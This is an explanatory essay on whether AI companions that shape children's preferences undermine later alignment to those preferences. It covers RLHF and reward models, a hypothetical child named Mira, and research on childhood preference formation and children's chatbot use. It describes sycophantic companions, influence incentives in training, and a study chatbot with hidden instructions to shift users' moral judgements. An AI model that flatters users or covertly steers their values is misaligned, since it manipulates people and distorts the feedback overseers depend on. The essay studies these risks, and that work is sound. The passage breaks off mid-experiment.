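# Aligning AI to human preferences that AI helped form in childhood

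## How can an AI system shape the preferences it is aligned to?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to a chosen standard, called the alignment target. The target can be people's preferences, a written set of principles, or human welfare. Developers of chatbots and AI assistants rely heavily on preferences, which are people's dispositions to rank or choose one thing over another. Preferences are narrower than values, which are general and lasting standards, such as honesty or loyalty, that underlie many preferences.

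Human preferences are a good target for alignment if they don't come from the AI itself. That is less certain for people who grow up with AI tutors and companions. They may want some things because of the AI systems they used as children, and as adults they will help decide how later systems behave. An AI-shaped preference is one that a person would not have, or would hold differently, without earlier contact with AI. Nobody yet knows how common or strong such preferences will be, because the children who first used chatbots in primary school have not grown up.

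### How developers train AI on people's choices

Preference-based training means training an AI system on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) call it arguably the most common approach to alignment.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same request, across some 33,000 requests. The researchers used these rankings to build a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they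 had the language model answer about 31,000 requests, used the reward model instead of the contractors to score each answer, and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a pair of scores into a probability. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives it in this form, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of answers A and B:

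$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Suppose answer A agrees with the user, answer B challenges the user, and people choose A in 80 of 100 comparisons. Training finds the gap that makes those choices most probable by minimizing an average penalty, where the penalty for each choice is −ln(probability of the answer chosen). A gap of 0 predicts a 50% chance of A and gives an average penalty of 0.69. A gap of 3 predicts 95% and gives 0.65. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the gap is ln 4 (about 1.39) and the formula predicts exactly 80%.

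So the fitted scores reproduce how often people choose each answer, but the formula doesn't include why they chose it or how they came to like that kind of answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing alignment techniques generally model a person's preferences as a single, static reward function, even though preferences change and AI can help change them.

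Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI say they aligned their models to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves, and do not claim to have captured human values in general. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time and followed instructions that the researchers wrote.

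Developers now combine human judgements with written principles and AI feedback. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. It then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which Claude uses to write training conversations and rank possible responses. Low cost is a large part of the appeal of AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Even so, he finds that AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, which the leading laboratories treat as a competitive advantage. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise describes RLHF as still the basis for getting human values into AI.

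### The loop through childhood

Ordinary training already contains a short version of the loop. Developers have people compare answers from their latest model, then use the comparisons to train the next one. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 model in 14 such stages. Lambert lists as an open question whether repetitive rating shifts the raters' own preferences, but a few weeks of paid work leave much less room for such a shift than a childhood does. In the longer loop, an AI system talks with a child for years, the child becomes an adult, and developers use the adult's judgements to train or evaluate a later system, which talks with the next children.

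A hypothetical child, Mira, is 9 in 2026. Her AI companion usually agrees with her. It tells her that her drawings are good and that her friend was the one in the wrong. By the time she turns 18 in 2035, she prefers advisers who agree with her. She takes a job rating answers for an AI company, which uses her ratings as evidence of what people want. A reward model trained on those ratings gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user, so the company's next model agrees a little more.

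If Mira picks the agreeing answer 80 times in 100, but would have picked it 60 times without the companion, the fitted gap is 1.39 instead of 0.41. The companion caused the difference of 0.98, but the company sees only the 1.39, and more ratings from Mira will only measure that figure more precisely. Her taste for agreement would not by itself prove that the companion influenced her, because raters were rewarding agreement before anyone had grown up with a chatbot. This is why the assumed figure without the companion is 60 and not 50.

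A single rater like Mira has little effect on the pooled gap. If one in ten raters is like her and the rest choose agreement 60 times in 100, the gap is 0.49, barely above the 0.41 it would be without raters like her. If half are like her, it is 0.85. The influence therefore grows slowly, as her cohort (the people born in the same period, who met the technology at the same age) makes up more of the adult population. It also depends on companions pushing children in a similar direction. If they push different children in different ways, the changes partly cancel in a pooled reward model, which would not happen if most homes used one of a few similar products. Paid rating is also only one of the ways this influence can reach an AI system.

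| Adult role | What the person contributes |
|---|---|
| Paid rater | Comparisons of answers, from which developers build reward models |
| User giving feedback | A thumbs up or down, or a choice between two answers, during everyday use |
| Author of training text | Articles, posts and books that later models learn from |
| Member of a public consultation | Opinions on how AI should behave, which a developer may use to revise its principles |
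| Laboratory employee | Instructions for raters, written principles, decisions about what to release |
| Customer | Requests that fill training sets, and money that favours some products over others |
| Voter | Support for politicians and laws that govern AI |

People in these roles express their own taste to different degrees. A paid rater has to follow instructions, but a user who taps a thumbs-up doesn't. In the InstructGPT project, customers' requests largely determined which tasks the model practised, so customers may have more influence than they realise. Authors may already be passing along some of AI's influence. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) cites findings that vocabulary typical of language models has entered academic writing and even podcasts. Adopting a model's vocabulary is far from adopting its values, but it does show that models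 can influence how people write and speak.

### The circularity argument

The worry about Mira generalises into an argument:

1. Developers train and judge AI systems largely by whether people prefer what those systems do.
2. Earlier AI systems partly form people's preferences.
3. This influence tends to draw preferences towards what AI systems already do.
4. Therefore a close match between an AI system and people's preferences is weak evidence that the system serves people well.

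Premise 3 is easy to leave out, but the argument depends on it because children could react against their companions. A teenager sick of flattery might come to want blunt advisers, and she would then rightly rate a flattering system poorly.

A match between a system's behaviour and people's preferences is weaker evidence that the system is good for them if earlier AI helped form those preferences. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all candidate systems serve people well, and that 90% of those match what people prefer. If AI did not influence the preferences, perhaps 30% of the bad systems match too, and finding a match raises the probability that a system is good from 50% to 75%. If earlier AI has accustomed people to the bad systems' behaviour, so that 80% of the bad systems match, the same finding raises the probability only to 53%. In general, passing a test is weaker evidence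 of quality when bad systems are more likely to pass it. A matching system may still be good. If Mira's companion had taught her to like advisers who check their facts, her ratings would fit a fact-checking system just as closely, but the close fit would again be little evidence of whether the system was good for her.

Each premise depends on different evidence. Premise 1 is about how AI laboratories work, and the main reason to doubt it is their growing use of written principles. Premise 2 depends on research into how adult preferences form and on studies of children who use AI. So far, the evidence comes mostly from adults. Tomašev and colleagues collect several experiments, including one in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This is good evidence that AI can change adults' beliefs, but it doesn't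 show how nine years with an AI companion would affect a child's preferences. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno take the loop seriously, but they concede that most studies of reliance on AI record intentions, adoption or self-reported use, and seldom observe people handing over an important decision.

Research on premise 3 is partly mathematical. Researchers study whether training objectives contain influence incentives, features that give a higher score for changing what people want. They also study whether repeated retraining settles at a stable point, a model that already fits the people it has influenced. The step to the conclusion also depends on whether anyone has a reference point, a standard for judging an AI system that the system's own influence does not change. Developers could use such a standard to check, independently of that influence, whether the system matches people's preferences.

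In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from similar premises and conclude that alignment should not stop at satisfying preferences. They want alignment researchers to measure how AI systems change people's preferences over time and to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Do written principles break the circle?

A developer could reply that premise 1 is out of date, since laboratories now train models towards published principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that even RLHF was never really about raters' personal preferences. A rater who says which answer is more helpful or more truthful is applying a standard, much as a dog show judge can give first place to a poodle while personally preferring terriers. On this view, Mira's liking for agreement should matter less, because her instructions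 specify what to reward.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's written framework for model behaviour, which includes norms against sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and extra safeguards for users under 18. A companion that followed those rules would not have flattered Mira.

But people write, interpret and revise the principles, and accept or reject the results. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text. The company revises it as it learns more about what users prefer, and usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead. Small revisions on that schedule can add up to a large change over nine years. Anthropic asked both outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on its constitution, so AI can also influence the text without first influencing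 people as children.

Public consultation has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed the text in response to some of the disagreements. That agreement was meaningful in 2025, when no adult had spent a whole childhood with a chatbot. If the company repeats the survey in 2035 with Mira's cohort and finds the same agreement, the result will be much harder to interpret, because chatbots may have helped form the preferences being surveyed.

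Written principles have a clear advantage over ratings because they are public and dated. A reader in 2035 can compare the new text with the old and see what changed, whereas a shift in a reward model's scores leaves no such record.

### Flattery and model collapse are different problems

A model can flatter a user within one conversation without changing the user's preferences. The user already likes praise, and the model supplies it even when that makes the answer less accurate. Another person can catch the flattery. Lambert mentions a proposed safeguard, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, in which the person who writes a request is not the person who rates the answers, so that the rater has no opinions of their own at stake. The safeguard does much less against the childhood loop, in which AI helps form the preferences it is later aligned to, because the second rater may have grown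 up with the same kind of companion as the first. The loop can also happen without flattery. A companion that never praises Mira might still teach her to want short answers or jokes.

Model collapse is a fault in training data that arises when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Rare facts and styles drop out, and small errors build up. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by mixing in human writing, drawing on several different models and filtering for quality. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno are concerned with a problem "one step upstream, in people", which these remedies do not fix. A filter can remove a paragraph that a chatbot wrote, but it would keep an essay in which Mira praises advisers who agree with her, because she wrote it herself.

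## Where do adult preferences come from?

The argument about Mira assumes that children, with or without AI, learn some of what they want from those around them, and that enough of it lasts into adulthood to affect their choices at 18 or 40. Researchers have good evidence for the first assumption but disagree about the second, partly because they study different kinds of preferences. Kanwal and Tran separate preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. A liking for praise is a short-term want, and a year of praise could strengthen it without changing a person's abstract values.

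### How children pick up preferences

Small children imitate readily, but they can copy someone's behaviour without coming to want what that person wants. Lee and Song (2022), in *Priming Behavioral Control Enhances Sharing in Preschoolers*, read stories to 64 children aged 3 and 4. Some heard about a character who held back from eating candies, and the rest heard a story without such restraint. The children then played a dictator game, in which one player decides alone how much to give to another. Those who had heard about restraint gave away more stickers. Lee and Song attribute this to self-control, since children of this age already know that sharing is fair but often fail to do it. If so, the story changed the children's behaviour without changing their idea of fairness.

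Conformity is ambiguous in the same way. Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello found in 2011 that four-year-olds often repeated an answer they could see was wrong after three other children had given it. They did so less when the others would not learn their answer, so some of the agreement was only public. Peer influence continues after early childhood. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which adolescents were especially sensitive to rewards and to their friends, which makes novelty and social approval matter more to them.

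Children also choose whom to believe. In experiments that Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris published in 2005, two adults gave different names to an unfamiliar object after one of them had misnamed ordinary things. Four-year-olds believed the adult who had been right, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so. Kathleen Corriveau and Harris found in 2009 that children of 3, 4 and 5 all started out trusting a teacher they knew over a stranger. When the familiar teacher made mistakes, the three-year-olds trusted her almost as much as before, while the five-year-olds lost much of their trust in her. These experiments tested trust about facts, such as whether an object is a ball or a shoe, which children can check more easily than a lesson about values, such as that winning matters more than playing fair.

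In 1994, Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow described how a child adopts an adult's standard as their own, which psychologists call internalisation. The child has to understand the message correctly and then accept it. Either step can fail. A boy who loses his toy for hitting his brother may conclude that he should hit him only when nobody is looking, or he may understand the rule but think it unfair. Grusec and Goodnow thought acceptance more likely when the child finds the demand reasonable and feels that the standard comes from within. On this account, repetition alone has little effect, and a warm companion who explains things has an advantage over a strict one.

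People's own choices can change their tastes too. After choosing between two things they like about equally, people tend to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that part of this shift is an illusion. Someone who gives two posters the same rating and then takes the first probably liked it slightly more all along, so a second rating will favour it even if no preference has changed. Experiments that rule this out still find some change. In 2020, Alex Silver and colleagues reported the effect in infants who could not yet talk. According to Kanwal and Tran, it is most common when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as many of a child's preferences are.

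### An added companion in Bonn and Cologne

Generous mothers tend to have generous children, but they pass on genes as well as an example. An experiment can separate the influence of companions from that of genes by randomly choosing which children get a new companion. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2017), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, did this with 590 families in two German cities. Each family had a low income, a single parent, or no parent with the school certificate that German universities require. The researchers randomly selected 212 of the families and passed their names to a mentoring charity. The other 378 were the control group.

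The mentors were volunteers aged 18 to 30, mostly university students. Each usually spent one afternoon a week with a child of about eight, going to the zoo, cooking or just talking. Mentor and child met 23 times on average over nine months. The researchers then measured prosociality, the disposition to help, share with and trust others, by averaging three scores: the share of tokens the child gave away in three dictator games with real toys at stake, the child's answers to questions about trusting people, and the mother's account of how considerate the child was.

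Children in the mentoring group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to lift a typical child past about 61 in 100 of the control children if scores follow a bell curve. The increase also closed the gap with a comparison group from better-off homes. Only 74% of the families drawn for the mentoring group got a mentor, so the effect on children who had one was probably nearer 0.37, assuming that being drawn had no effect by itself. The mothers knew whether their child had a mentor and might have exaggerated the benefit, but their reports gave the weakest of the three results, too weak to distinguish from chance. The clearest change was in what the children gave away in games run by interviewers who did not know which group each child was in.

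Two years after the mentoring ended, the difference was still 0.22. Both figures are imprecise. With samples of this size, the first could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.45, so the data are consistent with an effect that hardly fades or one that mostly disappears. Growing up changed the children more than the mentoring had. Over the same two years, they became more prosocial by an average of 0.44 standard deviations, whether or not they had been mentored.

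In a mentoring experiment that Kosse and colleagues published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020, the children who gained most had mothers who were themselves less prosocial or, less certainly, spent less time talking and playing with them. Kosse and colleagues conclude that the mentor substituted for something missing at home. This suggests that a newcomer's influence depends on what the child already gets from other people. However, every family in the experiment had volunteered, and paid professionals supervised the mentors.

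### Preschools and textbooks

Early education can shape children's ideas of fairness. In 2020, Alexander Cappelen, John List, Anya Samek and Bertil Tungodden reported on an experiment that randomly assigned American children aged 3 or 4 to a full-time preschool, a programme that trained and paid their parents, or neither. Both programmes aimed to help children do well. At 7 or 8, the children divided real rewards in a further set of experiments. Those who had gone to preschool were more egalitarian, while those whose parents had taken the training cared more about efficiency (making the total larger, even if the shares were unequal) relative to fairness.

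The longest follow-up concerns the Abecedarian Project, which began in North Carolina in the 1970s and gave randomly chosen infants intensive care and teaching until they started school. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* reports how participants played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People who had been in the programme strongly rejected unequal splits, including those that favoured them, even when refusing was expensive. In a second game, about trust, they planned further ahead. These results don't prove that a preference formed by age five lasted unchanged for 40 years. Such programmes also improve people's skills, health and economic success, and a more successful adult life may have taught the participants to insist on fair treatment.

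Textbooks can influence political views as late as high school. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school politics curriculum to one group of provinces at a time, with the stated aim of changing students' views. Pupils who started high school one year apart in the same province could therefore study different books. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University and compared the differences between consecutive year groups in provinces that had switched with those in provinces that had not. Students who had used the new books trusted government officials more, thought China was more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The typical shift was 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

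Cantoni and colleagues also calculated a persuasion rate, the share of people without a view who adopt it because of the books. If $p_0$ is the proportion who would hold the view anyway and $p_1$ the proportion who hold it after studying the new books, the rate is

$$f=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

The median rate across Cantoni and colleagues' questions was 8%. At that rate, if half of students would have held a view under the old curriculum, 54% would hold it under the new one. The researchers call this effect large compared with estimates for mass media, such as 3% to 8% for Fox News. The curriculum had this effect even though students knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, and could read other opinions online.

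The reform also had clear failures. Students' sense of national identity did not shift measurably, and their support for protecting the environment moved slightly against the reform's aim. Trust in banks, charities and people in general stayed the same, so the books had raised trust in officials specifically. Students of the new curriculum made fewer risky investments, but their political activity hardly differed. Peking University students are an academic elite, and less diligent pupils may have absorbed less.

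| Study | Age at exposure | What was added | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German mentoring (Kosse and colleagues) | About 8 | About 23 meetings with a mentor | Two years later |
| American preschool (Cappelen and colleagues) | 3 to 4 | Preschool or training for parents | At age 7 to 8 |
| Abecedarian Project | Infancy to about 5 | Intensive care and teaching | About 40 years later |
| Chinese textbooks (Cantoni and colleagues) | About 15 to 18 | Three years of politics lessons | Up to four years after leaving school |

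### Does early influence last?

Political scientists have argued for decades about when people form their political values. Some hold that people acquire their basic dispositions before adulthood and keep them. Others favor the impressionable-years hypothesis, which puts the decisive period later. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), an overview of the debate, gives this period as roughly 18 to 25 and finds some support for the hypothesis, especially in work that Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin published in 1989. They used American election surveys in which the same people answered the same questions several times between 1956 and 1980, and they separated real changes of mind from careless or inconsistent answers. Attitudes changed most among the youngest adults and were much more stable at later ages.

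Young adults may change more than older adults simply because more happens to them as they leave home, start work and meet new people. *Opening "Openness to Change"* (*Political Research Quarterly*) tests this explanation using the Watergate scandal, which Americans of every age lived through at once. Young adults still reacted more strongly, so they seem to give new information more weight.

If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the worry about childhood, because a preference that Mira acquires at nine still has to last through the years when people change their preferences most. But Krosnick and Alwin studied people old enough to vote, so their results can't establish whether a 20-year-old is more impressionable than a child. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* compares two groups of twins over time and finds more change between adolescence and young adulthood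 than among adults, which is consistent with people being most impressionable in either childhood or early adulthood.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people who grow up in hardship put security first for the rest of their lives, while those who grow up in comfort care more about self-expression, and that a society's values change as the second group replaces the first. Large international surveys find such differences between generations, but they are hard to interpret. If 70-year-olds in a 2026 survey care more about security than 20-year-olds, the reason may be that they were born in 1956 or simply that they are 70. Repeating the survey helps, but because age is always the survey year minus the birth year, researchers have to assume something about the effect of one of the three. The same difficulty will affect any comparison between people who had AI companions as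 children and people born earlier.

### Evidence from twins and adopted children

If early influence always lasted, people who grew up in the same home should remain alike after they leave it. Twin studies test this. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds grow up together. Call the genetic share of the differences between people $a^2$ and the share due to the environment that twins have in common $c^2$. In the simplest model, the correlations between identical twins and between fraternal twins are then

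$$r_{\text{identical}}=a^2+c^2 \qquad r_{\text{fraternal}}=\tfrac{1}{2}a^2+c^2$$

Subtracting the correlation between fraternal twins from the correlation between identical twins and doubling the result gives $a^2$, the genetic share of the variation. Kandler, Instinske and Bell (2025), in *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, quote correlations of 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins from earlier German research on authoritarianism, here meaning a preference for obedience, convention and collective security. By this method, genes account for 56% of the variation, the environment that twins share for 32%, and experiences they do not share for 12%. These estimates can be wrong because the model assumes that parents treat fraternal twins as similarly as identical ones, and that people do not choose partners who resemble them.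 In that research, the parents' own scores correlated at 0.45. When partners are alike, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the model wrongly attributes some of the twins' resemblance to upbringing.

*Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) applied this reasoning to twins at different ages. It found no genetic influence on political attitudes before adulthood, while the influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between ages 9 and 17. Among people in their early twenties who had left their parents' home, a sizeable genetic influence appeared and lasted through the rest of adult life, while the family's influence shrank. On this evidence, parents influence their children's politics strongly but temporarily. Since few companions spend more time with a child than parents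 do, this result is the best single reason to doubt that childhood influence lasts.

The newest test did not reproduce the 2009 pattern. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They had predicted that genetic influence would grow with age, but it did not change significantly. For authoritarianism, the influence of the environment that only the twins shared was negligible at 15 and important in adulthood, the opposite of what a fading home influence would produce. The researchers suspect that twins talk about politics more as they grow up, with each other and with common friends. They measured each attitude with only four questions, and they measured each person only once, so the age groups may differ for reasons other than age. The result is too rough to overturn the 2009 pattern, but it is a good reason not to treat that pattern as settled.

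Adoption studies offer another way to separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes, because adopted children do not inherit their adoptive parents' genes. *It Runs in the Family*, a study of Swedish adoptees, finds that growing up with a parent who runs for office strongly affects whether the child later runs too. The researchers find this hard to reconcile with twin studies in which the shared environment hardly matters for political participation. One possible reason is that running for office is a specific activity a child can watch a parent do, whereas a general outlook has many other sources.

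Twin studies explain why people differ from one another, so they also miss any influence that affects everyone equally. Better nutrition has raised average height in many countries, although genes still account for most of the variation in height among people who eat well. Likewise, if an AI companion made every child in a country slightly fonder of agreement, a twin study would not detect the effect, however long it lasted.

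Preferences keep changing in adulthood, and they reflect recent surroundings as well as early ones. PsyPost's *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* describes a study that followed twins for ten years. Genes and environment both helped keep the twins' political views stable, but changes in those views came mainly from environment. Kanwal and Tran add that older people increasingly put emotional balance and close relationships first.

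### Which preferences, and for how long?

The mentoring results and the research on choices suggest that a child's preferences are easiest to influence when they are still weak and nobody else is competing to form them. Specific attitudes also change more readily than broad ones. Chinese pupils, for example, came to trust officials without coming to trust people in general. Habits of sharing and ideas of fairness can be influenced from about age three, and a few dozen meetings can still shift them at eight. Political outlook forms later, mostly between the mid-teens and the mid-twenties. This suggests that the companion Mira has at nine is more likely to affect how she expects a friend or adviser to treat her than how she will vote.

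Only the mentoring experiment allows even a rough guess about how fast such an effect fades. Its effect fell by about a fifth in two years. At that rate, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations at age nine would shrink to about 0.10 by 18. If 60 in 100 young adults would otherwise prefer an adviser who agrees with them, and the underlying taste follows a bell curve, a shift of 0.27 would raise the 60 to about 70, and a shift of 0.10 would raise it to about 64. Reaching 80, the figure invented for Mira, would take a shift of about 0.59, roughly twice what the mentors achieved.

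Those numbers measure the effects of influences that ended. The mentors left after nine months, and the Chinese pupils stopped using their politics textbooks when they finished school. A companion that stayed with Mira from age 9 to 25 could keep reinforcing a childhood preference through the years when she would otherwise be most likely to revise it, so the preference would not need to last on its own.

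## Does AI change what children value?

An AI companion can reinforce a child's preferences only if the child uses it often and takes its replies seriously. Surveys now show fairly well how often children use AI. Researchers know much less about how it affects them, because most experiments with children measure trust, and most experiments on moral or political views involve adults.

### How much children use AI

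The American nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17 for its 2026 census of media use. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that 36% of 9-year-olds had used one, as had 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

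Mira is not yet a typical child, because trying a chatbot is very different from growing up with one. In the survey, 26% of 9- to 12-year-olds and 47% of teenagers used AI at least weekly. Those who had used it the day before the survey spent about an hour with it, whatever their age.

Few young users seem attached to AI. Only 15% of users aged 9 to 12 and 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot", and no other screen medium in the census had such a wide gap between use and enjoyment. Asked which one platform they couldn't live without, 4% chose ChatGPT, while 66% of the younger group chose YouTube. This is some reason to doubt that chatbots influence children much, but people can be influenced by things they don't enjoy. The Chinese politics textbooks shifted students' views, though presumably few students enjoyed reading them.

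NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a second survey, in which the JED Foundation, a mental health group, questioned 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17. Of these, 90% had used a chatbot, and nearly two-thirds used one both for schoolwork and for company or comfort. Common Sense Media's figure for any use is 65%, but it covers only free time, which may explain part of the difference.

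One hour a week with a chatbot adds up to about 50 hours a year. The German mentors, who made eight-year-olds measurably more generous, met each child for about 23 afternoons, or roughly 70 hours if each afternoon lasted three. A child who uses a chatbot for an hour a week would match that within a year and a half. An hour at the zoo with a student mentor probably influences a child more than an hour of homework help from a chatbot, but the exposure is large enough to take seriously.

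### Tutors, companions, chatbots and toys

Many pupils barely use the AI tutors their schools buy. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 355 American primary school pupils who had time set aside for an AI reading tutor. Some pupils worked alone and others had a human helper to encourage them. Of those working alone, only 61% in the first district and 53% in the second ever used the tutor. Counting those who never used it, pupils working alone averaged 2.2 minutes a week in the first district and 5.2 in the second, against the 30 minutes the provider recommends. Over about 22 weeks, that adds up to 48 minutes and just under two hours, respectively. The human helpers added roughly one minute a week in the first district and four in the second.

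Older pupils can be just as indifferent. The education news outlet Chalkbeat reports that pupils in a trial at 18 Tennessee middle schools rarely used the AI tutor Khanmigo when they had the choice. A research brief summarised in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, from Stanford's SCALE Initiative, likewise concludes that many students don't engage with AI tutors. Barshay (2026) describes an exception in *Same researcher, opposite results*, a maths tutor that did engage middle school pupils. But a tutor used for a few minutes a week is unlikely to change how a child reads, let alone what the child values.

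Developers design companion characters for a continuing relationship, so these are more likely to affect what children value. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used a companion and nearly a third turned to them for social or emotional connection. Yu and colleagues showed parents and developmental psychologists real conversations between young people and characters on the platform Character.AI. Some parents worried that a companion would promote values about sexuality or politics that conflicted with their family's. The psychologists paid more attention to patterns over time, such as growing dependence. The study recorded adults' fears but did not measure whether companions had changed young people's values.

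General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini fall between tutor and companion because a child can use the same app for homework and reassurance. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR that he uses chatbots for practice questions. He also said he was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

AI reaches the youngest children through toys. Earlier talking toys such as Mattel's Hello Barbie relied on narrow, task-specific AI (*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, 2026), whereas newer ones hold open-ended conversations. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged 5 and 6, who named an AI toy Gremmy and tucked it into a doll's bed. Days later, the 6-year-old mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran down and the toy told the 5-year-old to find a charger,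 he started searching the house. However, *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) cites research in which children did not simply accept the personality that a manufacturer had given an AI toy.

### Do children follow machines?

Children have yielded to social pressure from robots in a situation where adults did not. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) used a test that Solomon Asch devised in 1951. A participant looks at a line and says which of three other lines is the same length. The answer is easy to see, but everyone else in the room answers first, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all give the same wrong answer. Asch used human accomplices, and the 2018 study used three small humanoid robots as well as human accomplices.

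The researchers tested 60 adults, a third of them alone, a third with human accomplices and a third with the robots. The adults made more mistakes when humans misled them, but the robots had no measurable effect. They then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at an English primary school, 21 alone and 22 with the robots. The children with the robots did worse than those alone in the rounds where the robots were wrong, but no worse in the others. In the misleading rounds, 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer. Each round had two wrong lines, so careless mistakes would have matched only about half the time.

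Vollmer and colleagues didn't test children with human accomplices, so their results don't show whether a robot sways a child as much as a classmate would. The children also answered aloud, in front of the robots and an adult who treated the robots as fellow participants. Like the four-year-olds who publicly agreed with their peers, they may have known the right answer and kept it to themselves.

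Children are more discriminating when they can choose whom to believe. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) reports two studies, each with 80 American children aged 4 to 5 or 7 to 8. In the first, children heard a voice assistant and a friend of the experimenter answer the same questions. The older the children were, the more they trusted the assistant on facts and the friend on private matters, such as details about the experimenter. In the second, children chose which of the two to ask, and the same pattern appeared. Having a voice assistant in the family was unrelated to children's choices, so familiarity alone did not seem to build trust.

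Younger children may hold machines to a stricter standard than people. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), children aged 3 and 4 trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they kept trusting people who had made mistakes. *The Minds That Matter* compares children's trust in a robot that can think with their trust in one that can feel. From about age seven and a half, children preferred the thinking robot for factual questions but chose the two equally often for social ones. A child who uses a machine mainly to look up facts may still look to people to learn how to treat a friend.

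Language models might weaken that division, because they talk about friendship as fluently as about volcanoes. The early studies are small, and their findings differ. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), pupils built their own chatbots and judged how far to trust them. Middle school pupils trusted their chatbots more than the quality of the design justified, while high school pupils' trust matched the quality more closely. Some children called a chatbot trustworthy because it did what they had built it to do, even when they had built it to give wrong answers. By contrast, *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026), a preliminary study of children aged 8 to 10 playing a game with an AI, finds that trust varies from moment to moment as children check the AI's suggestions, question them or ask for evidence.

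A chatbot that talks like a friend can feel closer to a child without seeming more helpful. *I am here for you* (2025) compares adolescents' reactions to a chatbot like this and one that was open about being a machine. The adolescents rated the friendly one higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and slightly higher for trust (3.95 against 3.64), but found the two about equally helpful. If Grusec and Goodnow are right that children more readily adopt a standard that feels like their own, closeness may affect what they adopt more than accuracy does. But the study recorded first impressions and did not test whether anyone adopted a chatbot's standards.

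### A chatbot that argued about right and wrong

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, directly tested whether a chatbot can change moral judgements, but in adults. They recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely).

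After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and had hidden instructions to move the rating. If the participant had given more than 5, it brought up mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer. If the participant had given less than 5, it stressed points such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the four control rounds, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated the act again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated it once more about two weeks later.

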